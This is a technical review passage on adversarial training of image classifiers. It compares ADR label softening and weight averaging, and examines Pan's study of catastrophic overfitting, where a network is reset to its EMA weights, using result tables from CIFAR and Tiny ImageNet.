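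ADR raised every peak by about one to two points and reduced the decline that followed in all but one case. With plain adversarial training, though, about half of the decline on the two CIFAR datasets remained.

The formula for the labels suggests a reason. With a one-hot label y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw outputs is p − y, where p is the network's prediction. With ADR, it is p minus the new label. If the EMA and the network make nearly the same prediction and the temperature is 1, this becomes

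$$p - \lambda_x\,p - (1-\lambda_x)\,y = (1-\lambda_x)(p-y)$$

The gradient still points towards the one-hot label but is smaller. With λ at 0.95, it is 5% of its usual size on images the EMA classifies correctly, and 35% on an image where a wrong class leads the true one by 30 percentage points. ADR would therefore slow memorisation without stopping it, and would slow it least on the hard images. This inference best fits the end of a CIFAR-100 run, where the temperature reaches 1. On CIFAR-10, the higher temperature keeps the labels softer. The EMA is also given the unaltered image, so its prediction will differ somewhat from the student's.

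### Averaging on top of softened labels

ADR already maintains an EMA, so testing the EMA instead of the current network costs nothing extra. The best checkpoints had these accuracies under AutoAttack with plain adversarial training:

| Dataset and network | Neither | Averaging | ADR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.81% | 49.93% | 50.38% | 50.85% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 52.12% | 53.97% | 53.25% | 54.10% |
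| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.95% | 26.27% | 26.87% | 27.51% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 28.45% | 30.22% | 29.35% | 30.46% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.06% | 19.30% | 19.46% | 20.23% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-34-10 | 20.76% | 22.77% | 21.85% | 23.01% |

Averaging helped roughly half as much with ADR as without it, so their benefits partly overlap. On the larger network, averaging alone beat ADR alone on all three datasets, and adding ADR to averaging gained at most 0.24 points. Wu and colleagues kept the ResNet-18 settings for the larger network, which may have put ADR at a disadvantage. They do not give last-checkpoint accuracies for the averaged networks, so it is unclear whether using both methods narrows the gap further.

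On CIFAR-100, they also reported 28.50% for ADR and 26.03% for the mean teacher. The ADR network also used weight averaging and AWP. Because the mean teacher is an averaged network, the closest match is ADR with averaging only, at 27.51%. That reduces ADR's lead from about 2.5 points to 1.5, and the mean teacher's plain baseline was 0.8 points lower than ADR's.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse that mainly affects one-step training, whereas robust overfitting is a slow decline. *SORA* (2026) notes that during the collapse, robustness to the one-step attack rises rapidly while robustness to multi-step attacks disappears.

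In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined how the weights and their EMA change during such a collapse. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with batches of 128 images and an EMA decay of 0.9995. This setup came from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compares more than twenty methods on the same networks and schedule.

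Pan retrained the simplest one-step method and saved both sets of weights every 100 batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. Between two successive saves, the current weights changed as follows:

- Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%.
- Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.
- The cosine similarity between the one-step attack and a ten-step attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer pointed in a useful direction.

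Over the same period, the EMA's robust accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%. Pan had to recompute the EMA's batch-normalisation statistics to measure this, because with outdated statistics the model did no better than chance.

### Moving along the drift direction

Pan then measured the loss and the robust accuracy on a straight line between the two sets of weights. With w̄ for the EMA and w for the current weights, the points on the line are

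$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w-\bar w), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The network is the EMA at α = 0 and the current network at α = 1. Pan did this for twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after, and recomputed the attacks at every point.

The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every line and did not rise to form a barrier between the two networks. After the collapse, robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value from the EMA to the current weights, with most of the drop beyond α = 0.6 to 0.8.

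In Pan's interpretation, training cannot correct this drift. Each update follows the gradient of the training loss, and if the loss hardly changes along the direction of the drift, the gradient has almost no component that would move the weights back. The measurements support this, although catastrophic overfitting is partly defined by a flat training loss. The training loss is computed with the one-step attack, which the collapsed network still resists.

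### Resetting the weights to the average

If the EMA is still robust when the current weights collapse, training can restart from it. Pan's method tests the current weights after every epoch with ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the EMA replaces the current weights. The method allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart.

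The threshold of eight points comes from earlier runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse it fell by at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of eight triggered a reset at once, and the network finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, the run was identical up to that point, but the reset came one epoch later and the network finished at 7.94%. Pan attributes the failure to collapsed weights that had already entered the EMA.

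A control without a detector reset the weights at epoch 18 and rescued the same run, with a final accuracy of 49.99%. This suggests that the reset itself helps and that the detector only determines when to do it. But epoch 18 was just before the collapse, and Pan notes that adding measurements to the code can change which runs collapse, because it changes the random numbers. A reset might therefore avoid a collapse just by changing the course of training. Resetting to an ordinary checkpoint from a few epochs earlier would show whether the average matters, but Pan's controls do not include this.

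Pulling the weights continuously towards the EMA was less reliable. Every eight steps, Pan's version measured the disagreement between the EMA's predictions and the network's predictions under attack. If the disagreement exceeded a limit, it moved the weights towards the EMA in proportion to the excess. With a weak pull, four of five runs finished with about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, and one collapsed to 7.14%. The only run with a pull 2.5 times as strong finished at 8.15%.

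Pan explains that a permanent pull also undoes useful progress, but one run is weak evidence for a general rule. In multi-step training, Hwang and colleagues replaced the weights with the averaged weights after every epoch, and the networks became more robust.

### AutoAttack results on three datasets

The reset is only one part of Pan's method. The training loss also penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images, both for each image and across the whole batch. Pan designed this loss to keep the EMA robust. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack, where LIET and NuAT are strong earlier one-step methods:

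| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest one-step training | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| Multi-step PGD with an EMA | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Pan's method is the most accurate one-step method in the benchmark on all three datasets, and takes about half as long as multi-step training. But no reset took place in the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet runs, so the accuracies there come from the training loss alone.

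On CIFAR-10, two of four runs without resets collapsed to about 7.5%, while all four runs with the method finished above 50%. But only one of those four used any resets. The other run whose counterpart had collapsed did not collapse, even without a reset. Pan also calculates that four successes in a row would be compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

The method can also miss a collapse. In one collapsed run, accuracy on the held-out images stayed at 59.2% under ten-step PGD while test accuracy fell to 25.6% under 50-step PGD, so the detector would not have triggered a reset.

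### Why an average can survive a collapse but follow a slow decline

An EMA with a decay of 0.9995 covers about 2,000 steps, or five epochs in Pan's setup. The steepest part of the collapse took 75 steps, so weights from those steps made up less than 4% of the EMA when it ended. Robust overfitting that lasts 100 epochs takes about 39,000 steps, so the EMA soon consists almost entirely of weights from the decline. Averaging delays the damage by the same few epochs in both cases, which is much longer than a sudden collapse but much shorter than robust overfitting.

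This explanation is an inference, but it makes a rough prediction. Suppose the current weights stayed where they were after the collapse. The EMA would then move towards them and cover a fraction α of the distance after k steps, where

$$\alpha = 1 - 0.9995^k$$

Most of the robustness disappears beyond α = 0.6 to 0.8, which the EMA would reach after about 1,800 to 3,200 steps, or five to eight epochs. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, four of eleven EMAs also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights. The other seven had not collapsed by the end of training, which the simple calculation does not predict. The current weights keep moving after a collapse, so the EMA need not end up at the same point. On CIFAR-100, all nine EMAs collapsed, after 1 to 29 epochs.

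In *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023) used one-step adversarial training with a random start for 110 epochs. Both the final network and its EMA had a robust accuracy of 0%. They then made the average skip any step where the network's accuracy on attacked training images came too close to its clean accuracy, because the attack was then probably no longer working. (The paper's text states this rule the other way round, but its formula matches this version.) The new average had an accuracy of 46.53% under AutoAttack at the end of training. An EMA can therefore be robust after the network collapses if the collapsed weights never enter the average.

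Pan explains the EMA's survival differently, arguing that the drift has no preferred direction and so cancels out in the average. The mathematical argument for this is informal and does not hold as written. Pan describes drift whose squared size grows in proportion to the number of steps T, as in a random walk, and concludes that the squared size of the average shrinks as 1/T. But averaging cancels noise around a fixed point, not drift that keeps building up. The average position of a random walk also moves further from the start as T grows, with about a third of the variance of the current position.

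Pan's own results also suggest that averaging delays the collapse rather than preventing it. In the simplest one-step training, the EMA stayed robust when the weights collapsed, but resets did not fully rescue the method. It finished at 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's ordinary result for it. With no limit on resets, the detector triggered 68 in 100 epochs. Pan accepts that in this case the EMA drifts along with the weights.

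The same reset would probably do little against robust overfitting. The usual decline of about eight points on CIFAR-10 would reach the threshold only near the end of training, if at all. By then, an EMA that lags by five epochs would have declined almost as much, so training would have to return to much older weights.
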